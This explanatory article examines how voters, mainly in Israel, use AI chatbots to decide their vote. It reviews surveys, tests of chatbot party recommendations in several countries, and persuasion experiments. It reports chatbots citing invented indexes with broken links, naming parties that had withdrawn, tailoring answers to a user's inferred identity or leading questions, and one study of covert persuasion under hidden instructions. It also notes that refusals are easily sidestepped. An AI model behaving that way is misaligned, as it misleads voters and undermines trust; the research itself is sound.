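In American polls, about 10% of people had used AI to decide their vote or planned to, and a few weeks later about 3% were asking chatbots for suggestions on how to choose. As a rough guess, if Israeli intentions shrank in the same proportion, the 25% would fall to about 8% of Israelis online.

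This could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The Israeli figure includes people who were only leaning towards the idea, so it might shrink more than the American one. But Pew's interviews did not cover the final two weeks of the campaign, when many voters make up their minds. AlgoSoc cites earlier research showing that many Dutch people use voting advice applications only a few days before an election, and expects the same of chatbots.

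### Why Israel's figure might be higher

Israelis use chatbots more than Americans do. In the association's May study, 88% of internet users used ChatGPT, whereas about half of American adults use any chatbot. The AP-NORC figure of 10% of all adults would be about 20% of American chatbot users. If Israeli users were equally likely to want help deciding how to vote, nearly 18% of Israeli internet users would want it (20% of 88%). Wider use could therefore account for about half of the 15-point gap.

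The real effect is probably smaller. The Israeli percentage excludes people who are not online, and many of the 88% hardly use ChatGPT, since only 35% used it daily. People who open a chatbot once a month are less likely to consult it about an election than regular users, who make up more of the American group.

The party system is another possible reason. Kahan noted that Israeli voters had 38 lists to choose from, several of them with similar outlooks. Long ballots are common in the United States too. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes Robert Siebelink, a Californian who turned to Claude after facing 61 candidates for governor. But most of the contests in that article are primaries, where a party label doesn't separate the leading candidates. Siebelink ended up choosing between two Democrats, and Taylor wanted to know which of two candidates was more likely to keep out a Republican.

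An Israeli who wanted to replace Netanyahu faced much the same problem in the general election, with four similar opposition lists, while most Americans could simply follow their party in November. This difference would make Israelis more likely to want help, but the Dutch result is a reason for caution, because Dutch voters also choose among many parties and only 10% were likely to ask a chatbot. Some of them may not have needed one, because the Netherlands has two well-known voting advice applications, StemWijzer and Kieskompas. The Dutch survey is also about ten months older than the Israeli one.

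Age can't explain much of the gap. Israel has a younger population than either country, but even among the Dutch aged 18 to 34, only 17.2% said they were likely to ask a chatbot for advice.

The high figure among Arab citizens cannot explain the gap between Israel and the United States, since Jewish respondents alone were at 22.2% in the May study, more than twice the American 10%. The United States has a similar difference between groups. CaucusAI reported that 21% of voters of color expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 12% of white voters. In Israel, part of the reason may be that Arab voters have fewer people to discuss politics with. In the Israel Democracy Institute's survey, 45% of young Arabs said their families often talked about politics, compared with 60% of young Jews. This explanation is only a guess, and the evidence for it covers only 18- to 22-year-olds.

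The wording of the Israeli question could produce a gap of the same size even if the countries did not really differ. "Another online service" is probably the less important part of the wording. Taken literally, the phrase covers Google, which 62% of the American voters in the Change Research poll expected to use to learn about candidates. If Israelis had understood it that broadly, far more than 25% should have said yes. Most of them must have had something narrower in mind, such as a chatbot or an election quiz.

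The phrase "positively considering" probably matters more. In the Dutch survey, counting people who might ask a chatbot raises the figure by 13 points, nearly as much as the difference between the Israeli and AP-NORC results. Not all of those people were leaning towards asking one, so the effect in Israel was presumably smaller, but it could still be several points.

Heavy use of AI and broad question wording could each explain about half of the gap, but the available surveys can't separate their effects. Asking an Israeli sample the AP-NORC question would show how much of the gap is due to wording.

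## Tests of what chatbots answer when asked how to vote

Chatbots can recommend different parties to the same voter. Two days before the election, Kahan gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok the same questionnaire of an invented voter's political opinions and asked each one whom to vote for. The voter wanted a tough line on security together with a regional agreement, a free-market economy, the separation of religion and state, a constitution and a broad government. ChatGPT and Claude ranked Yashar first, Gemini chose Beyachad and called it a 92% match, and Grok ranked the Democrats first.

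The chatbots agreed more on which lists were relevant to this voter than on their first choice. From 38 lists, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all picked out Yashar, Beyachad and Yisrael Beytenu. Only Grok left out Yisrael Beytenu.

A second invented voter was on the hard right and wanted the destruction of Hamas, a free market, a stronger Jewish identity and judicial reform. According to SunMedia's *AI Adds to the Confusion Before Israel's Election* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the same test, ChatGPT and Grok favored Likud, the Religious Zionist Party and Otzma Yehudit, all from Netanyahu's bloc. Gemini put Beyachad third. Claude at one point recommended Blue and White, which had withdrawn from the race.

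### When several lists fit one voter

Some of these differences are not errors. Yashar and Beyachad both suited the first voter, and the questionnaire did not establish which was the better match. Two voting advice applications can also disagree about such a voter.

Grok's choice of the Democrats is harder to defend. They are a left-wing party, and the voter had asked for a free-market economy and a tough line on security. The choice makes sense only if the voter cared more about separating religion and state than about both of those, and the voter had not said so.

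Unlike a percentage from a voting advice application, Gemini's 92% does not come from a published formula, so it has no definite meaning. It also makes a close choice between two similar parties look easy.

Mentioning Blue and White was an understandable mistake. A September i24NEWS poll still gave the party 1.1%, so Claude may have relied on articles that were a few weeks out of date.

Some of the disagreements could also affect the result more than others. Yashar, Beyachad and the Democrats were all in the opposition bloc and all cleared the threshold, so the first voter would have helped the same side whichever chatbot they followed. The hard-right voter would have switched blocs by choosing the third name in Gemini's list.

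Tests in Israel and elsewhere have found four faults, and a chatbot can have any of them without the others:

- **Inconsistency:** the same chatbot gives different answers to the same question.
- **Lean:** it names some parties more often, and others less often, than voters' opinions justify.
- **Factual error:** it gets a party's position, the list of parties running or the voting rules wrong.
- **Fitting the answer to the user:** the answer depends on who the user seems to be or what they seem to want to hear.

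A chatbot that recommended Likud to everybody would be perfectly consistent and might get every fact right, but its lean would be extreme.

### Direct questions and indirect ones

Chatoptic, the startup Pavel Israelsky co-founded, ran a larger Israeli test using personas, which are invented voters with set traits or opinions. According to The Times of Israel, the company created 26 personas, each with its own fears and desires, including a farmer in the north, a young woman in Tel Aviv, and ultra-Orthodox and Arab voters. It used them to question ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, Grok and Gemini, and analyzed 7,051 quotations from the answers.

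Israelsky was surprised that the chatbots refused to answer direct questions. Chatoptic got party names only by asking about issues instead. Israelsky loosely called these answers recommendations. A list of parties that emphasize the cost of living is information that a voter could check against the parties' programs. It becomes closer to a recommendation when the chatbot names three of 38 parties and the user looks no further.

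News sites supplied 84% of the material that the answers relied on, and social media only 4%. Israelsky thought this made manipulation harder, since anyone can invent posts to glorify a candidate but only journalists and editors decide what a news site publishes. That is true of crude manipulation, but news sites also print what politicians say, and some have strong political loyalties. The Times of Israel gives the television station Channel 14 as an example. A chatbot that draws mostly on news coverage will also tend to have more information about parties that get a lot of it.

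Chatoptic has a commercial interest in these findings. It normally measures how visible brands are in chatbots' answers, and a test showing that chatbots name some parties and not others is good publicity for that service. The 7,051 quotations are also less evidence than they may seem, because they average about 54 for each pairing of a persona with a chatbot, and one answer can contain several.

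The test probably dates from June, since a repost of the article was apparently online by the middle of that month. The parties had not yet submitted their final lists, so the results for particular parties may not match what voters would have seen in October.

The article's date also matters for the association's survey, because the article already mentions that one in four Israelis was considering using AI. If the article did appear in June, the 25% must come from the association's May study and not from new interviews in August. Keren Shachar's October opinion article for ynet, *Even the Chatbot Is Flattering Me for a Vote* (2026), also suggests that the May study is the source, because its link for the 25% leads to the association's page for a 2026 survey of social media use.

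Shachar ran her own test on ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini. She asked questions such as "whom should I vote for in the 2026 elections?" and "which is the best party in Israel?" in several languages and under several personas. In new accounts with no history, all four usually refused and named a party only in isolated cases.

In the United States, Evertune's *What AI Models Are Saying to Voters Ahead of the Midterms* similarly reported that none of six services, including ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, would name a candidate when asked directly. Evertune, too, sells companies information about how AI presents them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, developers train Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to avoid political questions that could expose biases.

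These refusals are easy to get past, though. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters*, a Tech Policy Press commentary, reports that chatbots, including Claude, suggested candidates to watch after being given minimal information. Kahan got party rankings by supplying a list of opinions. People who explain what they care about are therefore likely to get names of candidates or parties, so refusals mostly affect those who simply ask how to vote and then give up.

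### Leaning towards some parties

No large published test shows which parties chatbots favor in Israel, but such tests exist for the Netherlands, Denmark and Hungary, which all have several competing parties. In each country, researchers tested chatbots on invented voters with known views.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a test of four chatbots eight days before the election of 29 October 2025. Its press release, *AP warns: chatbots give biased voting advice* (2025), compares them with the voting advice applications Kieskompas and StemWijzer. The four were ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok, according to Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025). The authority asked the chatbots for the three parties that best matched each of 1,500 invented voter profiles.

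In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. For one chatbot, which the press release does not name, the share was more than 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. The chatbots tended to suggest the PVV to voters with any preference for the right and GroenLinks-PvdA to voters with any preference for the left.

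How far this departs from a fair result depends on how many of the profiles matched each party. Reports of the test name ten parties. If the authority had divided its profiles evenly among those ten, an accurate chatbot would have put the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in about 20% of cases. With more parties, the share would be lower.

The treatment of smaller parties is clearer evidence of a lean, because it doesn't depend on the mix of voters tested. *Don't Ask AI for Election Advice* (University of Amsterdam, 2025) reports that four parties (BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK) almost never came up, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. The centrist party D66, which went on to finish first in the election, also rarely came up as a first choice.

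The authority attributed the faults to the way chatbots work and did not accuse the developers of favoring anyone on purpose, according to TRT World's *AI chatbots 'unreliable and biased' in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*. One likely mechanism is that a model generates probable text, and the most probable party name after a description of a right-wing voter is the one writers mention most often in that context. Such a model would recommend the same party to nearly every right-wing voter.

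The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* describes two experiments in which Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues found a different pattern. Denmark's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Society (CAISA) collected the data in February and March 2026 on models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families.

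In one test, the researchers had the models answer the political statements in Danish candidate tests, questionnaires that candidates fill in so voters can compare them. They placed each model on two scales, one for economic policy and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. All the models were in the center or left of it, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative.

In the other experiment, the researchers created fictional voters from real candidates' answers and asked the models which party each voter should support. The models recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some never recommended the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice.

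The three parties that the models recommended too often come from the far left, the center and the free-market right. So a model that answers policy questions like a Social Democrat doesn't necessarily recommend the Social Democrats to voters. Many studies measure only a model's own opinions, which makes them a poor guide to its recommendations.

The Danish test has two limits. Candidates do not always agree with their own party, so some voters built from their answers may have fitted another party better. The models also had no background material and relied on their training, whereas many chatbots now search the web before they answer.

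### The Hungarian test

The Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a Berlin-based group known as Liberties, avoided both problems. It used the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini as an ordinary voter might, in a browser set to Hungarian and on a Hungarian internet connection. It also invented voters whose opinions it copied from party positions collected by Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting advice application. Each voter therefore matched one party perfectly, and a chatbot that put another party first was wrong.

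Liberties published *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), a preliminary report, on 7 April, five days before the Hungarian election. The researchers used five voter profiles and two questions. One question listed the voter's views and asked whom to vote for, and the other asked for a percentage match with each party. They asked each chatbot each question ten times per profile, for a total of 200 answers, which two people coded independently.

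The preliminary report covers two profiles. One matched Fidesz, Viktor Orbán's governing party, and the other matched Tisza, the opposition party led by Péter Magyar. The table shows how the chatbots answered when asked whom to vote for.

| Share of ten answers | Fidesz profile | Tisza profile |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT treated the matching party as the main option | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini treated the matching party as the main option | 100% | 10% |
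| ChatGPT mentioned Tisza at all | 10% | 20% |
| Gemini mentioned Tisza at all | 50% | 70% |

Half of ChatGPT's answers to the Tisza voter named the Democratic Coalition as the closest match. Polls consistently showed that the party had no significant chance of reaching the 5% needed to enter parliament, so someone who followed the advice would probably have wasted their vote. Tisza went on to win a two-thirds majority.

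Ten answers per cell is a small sample. A chatbot that recommended Tisza a quarter of the time would still leave it out of all ten answers in about one test out of 18. But chance can't plausibly explain Gemini's results. If Gemini recognized both parties equally well, a split of ten out of ten against one out of ten would occur far less than once in a thousand tests.

ChatGPT also never gave Tisza a percentage, though it gave figures to several parties that weren't running. Gemini included Tisza in 90% of its answers to that question.

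Arning (2026), in the Liberties article *2026 Hungarian Elections and AI*, suggests that a lack of information about other parties might explain the preference for Fidesz, but leaves the question open. The guess is reasonable, since Orbán had governed for 16 years and Tisza was a new force. However, the Moderates and the Denmark Democrats both first ran for the Danish parliament in 2022, and the models recommended one too often and the other hardly at all.

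The Israeli tests give some reason to think that a party's newness is a smaller obstacle than it was in Hungary. Yashar and Beyachad were both new in 2026, yet three of Kahan's four chatbots picked them out easily, possibly because they searched recent news. Kahan's test also came seven months after the Hungarian one, and chatbots develop quickly.

Liberties campaigns for stricter rules on AI, so it had a reason to emphasize failures, but it published its prompts and described its findings as indicative rather than definitive. *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, Simon's later account of the full study for Liberties, reports that both chatbots often failed to find the right party, with Tisza the clearest case. Simon does not claim that the mistakes affected the election result.

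In these tests, both chatbots often said first that they could not tell anyone how to vote or calculate an exact match, and then ranked the parties anyway. Simon suggests that this careful opening may make the rest of the answer seem more trustworthy. That is plausible, but the study examined only the answers, not readers' reactions to them.

Simon also criticizes the chatbots for paying almost no attention to tactical voting, electoral thresholds or possible coalitions. The same is largely true of voting advice applications. This is a serious gap in Israel because of the country's electoral threshold. A chatbot could in principle warn a voter that a list may fall below the threshold, which a fixed questionnaire can't easily do.

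Chatbots leaned in different political directions in these countries. They favored the far right and the left in the Netherlands, three parties scattered across the political spectrum in Denmark, and a right-wing government in Hungary. The foreign studies therefore make it likely that chatbots leaned towards some Israeli parties, but they don't indicate which ones, and the Israeli tests are too small to show this.

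### Repeating the question

Kahan's result shows how difficult it is to interpret a handful of answers. Suppose that all four chatbots were exactly alike and that, given the first questionnaire, each would put Yashar first half of the time, Beyachad 30% of the time and the Democrats 20% of the time. The chance that all four would choose the same party on a single try is

$$0.5^4 + 0.3^4 + 0.2^4 \approx 0.07$$

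or about 7%. Four copies of one chatbot would therefore disagree more than nine times out of ten. Kahan's results are compatible with real differences between the products, but also with ordinary variation in each of them. Only repeating the questionnaire many times on each chatbot would separate the two.

The Hungarian test did repeat its questions, and the answers varied widely. Given the same Fidesz prompt, ChatGPT put the match with the Socialist party MSZP at 25–35% in one answer and 60–70% in another. A user who asks only once wouldn't see this variation. Gemini's 92% for Beyachad may have been just as unstable.

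A few prompts can prove that a fault exists. Claude recommended a party that had withdrawn, and one such answer is enough to show that this can happen. Researchers need many more answers to find out how often it happens, or whether Grok favors the Democrats. A share of 56% has a margin of error of about 31 points with ten answers and about 2.5 points with 1,500.

Large tests can also show which part of a question changes the answer. Miyazaki and Hall collected 36,300 answers about a Japanese election with 11 parties on the proportional ballot. They tested five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI with invented voters who held one of 25 sets of policy views, and varied the voters' gender, region and type of area independently of those views. If two voters with the same views but different genders get different answers, the researchers can attribute the difference to gender. Chatoptic's personas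 don't allow that comparison, because the farmer and the young woman in Tel Aviv differ in their concerns as well as their demographics.

A large test can still be unrealistic. Thousands of answers to the same artificial prompt can show very precisely how a chatbot responds to that prompt, but few people give a chatbot a complete and tidy list of their policy views. Mia Taylor, the Los Angeles voter in The Philadelphia Inquirer, sent a photograph of a ballot instead.

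Results also go out of date. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, describes a project that put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost every day from July to November 2024. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, the models associated Biden less strongly with almost every adjective except "incompetent". They associated Harris more strongly with "charismatic", "compassionate" and "strategic", and Donald Trump more strongly with "competent" and "trustworthy". The researchers did not claim that the change of candidate caused all of these shifts. But the shifts show that a test from the summer may not describe what a chatbot tells voters in the last week of a campaign. Developers have also replaced many of the models tested in the Dutch and Danish studies.

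### Factual errors

Factual errors are easier to judge than recommendations because there is usually a right answer. In the Hungarian test, both chatbots mentioned parties that weren't running in every answer to the Tisza voter. Gemini gave one of these parties, Momentum, a percentage match each time. Claude made the same kind of mistake when it recommended Blue and White.

When Shachar used new accounts, two of the four chatbots supported their answers with political diagnostic tools and indexes that don't exist. The links they supplied were broken or led to unrelated articles. This did not happen every time, or always with the same chatbot. An invented index is worse than a wrong party name in one respect, because it makes a guess look like a measurement. Users can catch it fairly easily, but only if they click on the link.

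The best recent figures on errors come from the United States and concern voting logistics, such as how and where to vote. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or out of date. The rate varied widely by chatbot. It was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%.

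Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the interface for software developers instead of the ordinary website. This objection is reasonable in general, since companies often add instructions and web search to the public version of a chatbot, and a test that bypasses them can make the chatbot look worse than it is. But the nonprofit said it got comparable results on Claude's website, which largely answers the objection. Microsoft did not raise a similar objection about Copilot, and said it had improved the chatbot's answers about elections.

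An earlier American test produced much worse results. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The study also found that 90% of election answers failed, but that figure is less useful because it combines accuracy, bias and choice of sources. An answer that was correct and fair but cited a weak source would count as a failure.

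Comparing the 36% with NPR's 14% doesn't show whether chatbots improved between May and October, because the questions were different. A long answer about a candidate's record has more room for error than a short one about a polling place. The difficulty of the questions also affects comparisons with older results. In 2024, expert testers for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* judged about half of chatbots' answers inaccurate. In one of those answers, Meta's Llama 2 said that voters in California could vote by text message, which no American state allows.

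Chatbots' mistakes about voting logistics matter less in Israel than in the United States, because Israel registers voters automatically and applies the same rules everywhere, while American rules vary by state and sometimes by county. Israelis are more likely to suffer from mistakes about which lists are running, who has merged with whom or what a new party has promised, all of which changed during the campaign.

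The quality of a chatbot's answers may also depend on the language of the question. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study of election questions in ten American states, tested this by putting 200 questions to each of six models in both English and Spanish. A similar comparison of Hebrew and Arabic would be useful in Israel, because Arab respondents showed more interest in using AI to help decide how to vote.

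### Fitting the answer to the user

A chatbot needs to consider a user's opinions to suggest a suitable party, so it is reasonable for its answer to change with them. The chatbot is at fault if it relies on who the user seems to be, or if it gives the answer that a leading question invites.

Shachar first noticed this in her own ChatGPT account, which held months of drafts and questions about work. When she asked whom to vote for, ChatGPT refused to say. She then told it to answer based on the information it had about her, and it named Yair Golan and the Democrats, citing liberal values, civil rights and social democracy. She had never told ChatGPT how she voted and did not tell her readers, so they can't judge whether the guess was right.

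She then asked friends, acquaintances and colleagues to put the same questions to chatbots in their own accounts and send her the conversations. She found that a chatbot was much more likely to name a party once it had enough history to draw conclusions about the person. This is a better comparison than her own case, where the second prompt had openly asked for a guess. Still, her contacts were not a random sample of Israelis, and they may have sent her striking conversations more often than dull ones.

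If the pattern holds more widely, tests with new accounts understate how often chatbots give voting recommendations. Researchers use new accounts because a chat history would make their results impossible to repeat. But regular ChatGPT users, who are the people most likely to ask it about an election, generally have one.

The 2024 project that Kulp describes found a simpler version of the effect. The models' answers tended to shift when a user added a statement such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic", though some models shifted more than others. These statements deserve different treatment because only the first is about the user's politics. A chatbot that answers differently because a user is Hispanic is applying a generalization about a group to one person. The Israeli equivalent would be to assume that an Arab voter wants an Arab-led list, or that a religious voter wants a party led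 by rabbis.

The wording of a question can have a similar effect without any personal details. Ynetnews journalists reported in *AI bots sway voters four times more than campaign ads, studies show* that they asked Gemini to persuade them to vote for Netanyahu, and it gave a long account of political and diplomatic moves that it said had benefited the country. When they then asked why he was unfit to be prime minister, it made an equally forceful case against him. According to the first answer, Netanyahu's policies had helped to build Israel's technology industry, while according to the second, the government's judicial overhaul had made foreign investors reluctant to enter the market.

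Both points could be true, and Gemini did what the journalists asked. But a voter who asks only one of the questions hears only one side of the argument, and people tend to ask the question that suits what they already think. This problem is hard for users to notice, because they have no reason to check an answer they agree with.

Researchers at MIT are studying how answers vary between users on a larger scale. Hsu reported in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III thought it was too early to draw definitive conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy because they were still working out how to analyze the data. But Berinsky thought it was clear that voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

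## Experiments on whether a chatbot changes what voters know or choose

A chatbot's errors and leanings affect an election only if people act on its answers. Researchers have studied this in experiments by randomly assigning people to groups that have different conversations. If the groups are large enough, any clear difference between them afterwards is due to the conversations.

Most of these experiments used chatbots instructed to change people's minds. Someone who asks ChatGPT which party list to choose is in a different situation, so the results don't apply directly to the 25% in the association's survey.

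### Conversations about candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, December 2025) describes experiments run before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 to 100 between the two leading candidates, talked with a chatbot for a few minutes, and then placed themselves again. The chatbot argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random. According to a press summary from Nature Asia, it was instructed to be positive, respectful and fact-based.

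The main results compare people who talked to one candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the other's.

| Election | Participants | Difference on the 0–100 scale (95% range) | Difference in the share who would vote for each candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points (2.0 to 3.7) | Harris 3.1 points, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points (7.5 to 12.6) | Carney 8.4 points, Poilievre 9.8 |
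| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 points (6.7 to 13.2) | Trzaskowski 9.5 points, Nawrocki 6.3 |

News reports often gave a different American figure. Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reported that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris after talking with a pro-Harris chatbot, while Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump after talking with a pro-Trump one. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) puts the effect on Trump supporters at roughly four times that of campaign ads. These figures leave out people who already agreed with the chatbot, whose likelihood of voting rose by two to three points on a separate 0–100 scale.

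A four-point move on a preference scale changes someone's vote only if they started near the middle. A person who goes from 20 to 24 still supports the same candidate, so the move doesn't mean that 4% of people changed their vote. For this reason, the researchers also asked participants how they would vote if the election were that day. The share of Americans who chose Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation with a chatbot that argued for her, and the share who chose Trump rose by 1.4 points after a conversation with one that argued for him. In Canada, the increases were about five points for Mark Carney and seven for Pierre Poilievre. Participants gave these answers minutes after the conversation, and nobody knows how many later voted that way.

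The team contacted the American participants again more than a month later. About a third of the immediate change in preference remained, or a quarter on the cautious assumption that the 16% who didn't return had gone back to their old views. These estimates link each person's later answers to their earlier ones, which makes a small lasting effect easier to detect. In a plain comparison between people who had talked with Harris's chatbot and those who had talked with Trump's, about 26% of the original difference remained, which was too little to rule out zero. The Harris chatbot group was still three points more likely to name Harris as their choice, but the two groups no longer differed in the share naming Trump.

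Conversations with AI can also change what people do. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), researchers recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models urge them to support a cause, for example by donating money or signing a real petition with their name and email address. This had sizable effects on their behavior. But participants could sign a petition immediately and in about a minute, whereas voters may have weeks to hear other arguments before they vote.

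### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Science published a much larger study in the same month, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. The researchers had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

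In conversation, the leading models of early 2025 moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points. A 200-word message by the same kind of model moved them by 6 or 7, so being able to answer people's objections added to the effect. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

The study varied several features of the chatbots to see which ones mattered:

- Information about the participant added 0.4 points on average.
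- Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points.
- An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points, compared with a simple instruction to be persuasive.
- Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

A chatbot that knows a user well can choose a party to suit them, as ChatGPT readily did when it guessed Shachar's party from her history. It is somewhat reassuring that, on this evidence, personal information makes a chatbot only slightly more persuasive.

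Facts also mattered most in the Nature experiments. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the difference in preference fell from 10.0 points to about 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

Across all conversations in the Science study, 81% of the claims were accurate. But only 62% of claims by the newer version of GPT-4o were accurate when its instructions emphasized information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. It would make more than 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate.

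False claims don't seem to make a chatbot more persuasive, though. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell slightly and it became no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of both papers, suspects that a chatbot pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts to invent them, AIhub reports. A voter therefore has most reason to be careful with an answer that contains many specific claims, even though it looks the best researched.

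Earlier research cited in the Science paper found that people are easier to persuade about candidates they know less about. That could explain why the American effects were so small, since most voters had firm views of Trump and Harris. It also fits another experiment by Lin and colleagues, on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalizing psychedelic drugs. Among 193 voters without strong views on the question, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for "yes" ended up nearly 23 points more favorable than those who talked to one arguing for "no". By the same reasoning, a chatbot could probably change more Israeli minds about Yashar's program than about Netanyahu.

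The evidence that chatbots are more persuasive than campaign ads is weaker than headlines suggest. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, directly compared a chatbot with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds on three policy issues and found no consistent evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive. AI may do better in written argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than skilled people when both had to type.

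### Persuasion during everyday use

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a political subject with a chatbot designed to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one that worked much like ChatGPT, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

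One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue, whenever the subject fit naturally, against the user's opinion on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone). The other two groups used an ordinary version. After eight weeks, people in one of those two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Hidden persuasion for eight weeks | One open conversation |
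|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in votes on an imagined ballot proposal | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The hidden arguments had few chances to influence participants. Participants had to hold at least ten conversations a week to be paid, but after five weeks only a third of the first group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60%.

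Lack of exposure explains at most part of the difference. If the entire effect came from the 60% who saw a mention, it would be 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations, for those people. That is still only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so a passing remark in an answer about something else evidently has much less effect than an argument.

Other evidence suggests that such openings are rare. According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), requests for information, writing and work on documents made up 89.5% of what users typed in political conversations.

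These results make it unlikely that a company could quietly move many Israeli votes by having its chatbot slip in remarks about a party. They are less reassuring about voters who ask for a recommendation. The hidden persuasion was limited by a shortage of openings, but these voters raise the subject themselves and pay attention to the answer. However, an ordinary chatbot has no instructions to win them over and will usually present several parties if asked. Its advice could therefore have a much smaller effect than the open conversation did, but the experiment did not measure this.

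Trust also affects how persuasive a chatbot is. Kahan's ynet article cites a study in PNAS Nexus, most likely *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), which had come out 16 days earlier. In the experiment, 2,144 Americans who believed something that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, discussed it with ChatGPT. Some of them first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party, which made it less persuasive.

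Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the strongest warning. Participants who read this warning stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short general warning also gave some protection.

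In the PNAS Nexus study, nearly three-quarters of the effect still remained with the strongest warning. This is consistent with Bezeq's finding that one in three Israelis accept an AI's recommendation even when they doubt it. The PNAS Nexus study also shows that a chatbot's persuasiveness can be useful, since the chatbot was correcting mistakes.

### What voters learn from chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, studied chatbots as a source of information in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). The study began by surveying 2,499 people in the four days after the British general election of 4 July 2024. It found that 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of all eligible voters, had used one to look into politics or current affairs before the vote.

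The 13% figure is probably an upper limit. In the same survey, only 9% named chatbots as a source of political information over the previous four weeks, compared with 54% for television. The question also covered political research in general, so the figure is more comparable to Pew's 8% for election information than to the Israeli 25% for help with a decision.

Most of the British users (60%) said chatbots had not influenced their voting intentions. Among those who did feel an influence, 79% said it had encouraged them to vote. These are the users' own impressions, and the 87% who rated the chatbots as accurate had not necessarily checked.

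The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,147 people. Each participant researched two of four subjects (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy), using either a search engine or one of three chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral. Before and after, they rated true and false statements on all four subjects, and the two they hadn't researched served as a comparison.

Participants' research increased their belief in true statements and reduced their belief in false ones, by almost the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes and search engine users about 20. Participants' opinions also became somewhat more progressive, equally in both groups. A change of opinion after using a chatbot therefore does not prove that the chatbot was biased, because the same information from a search engine can have the same effect.

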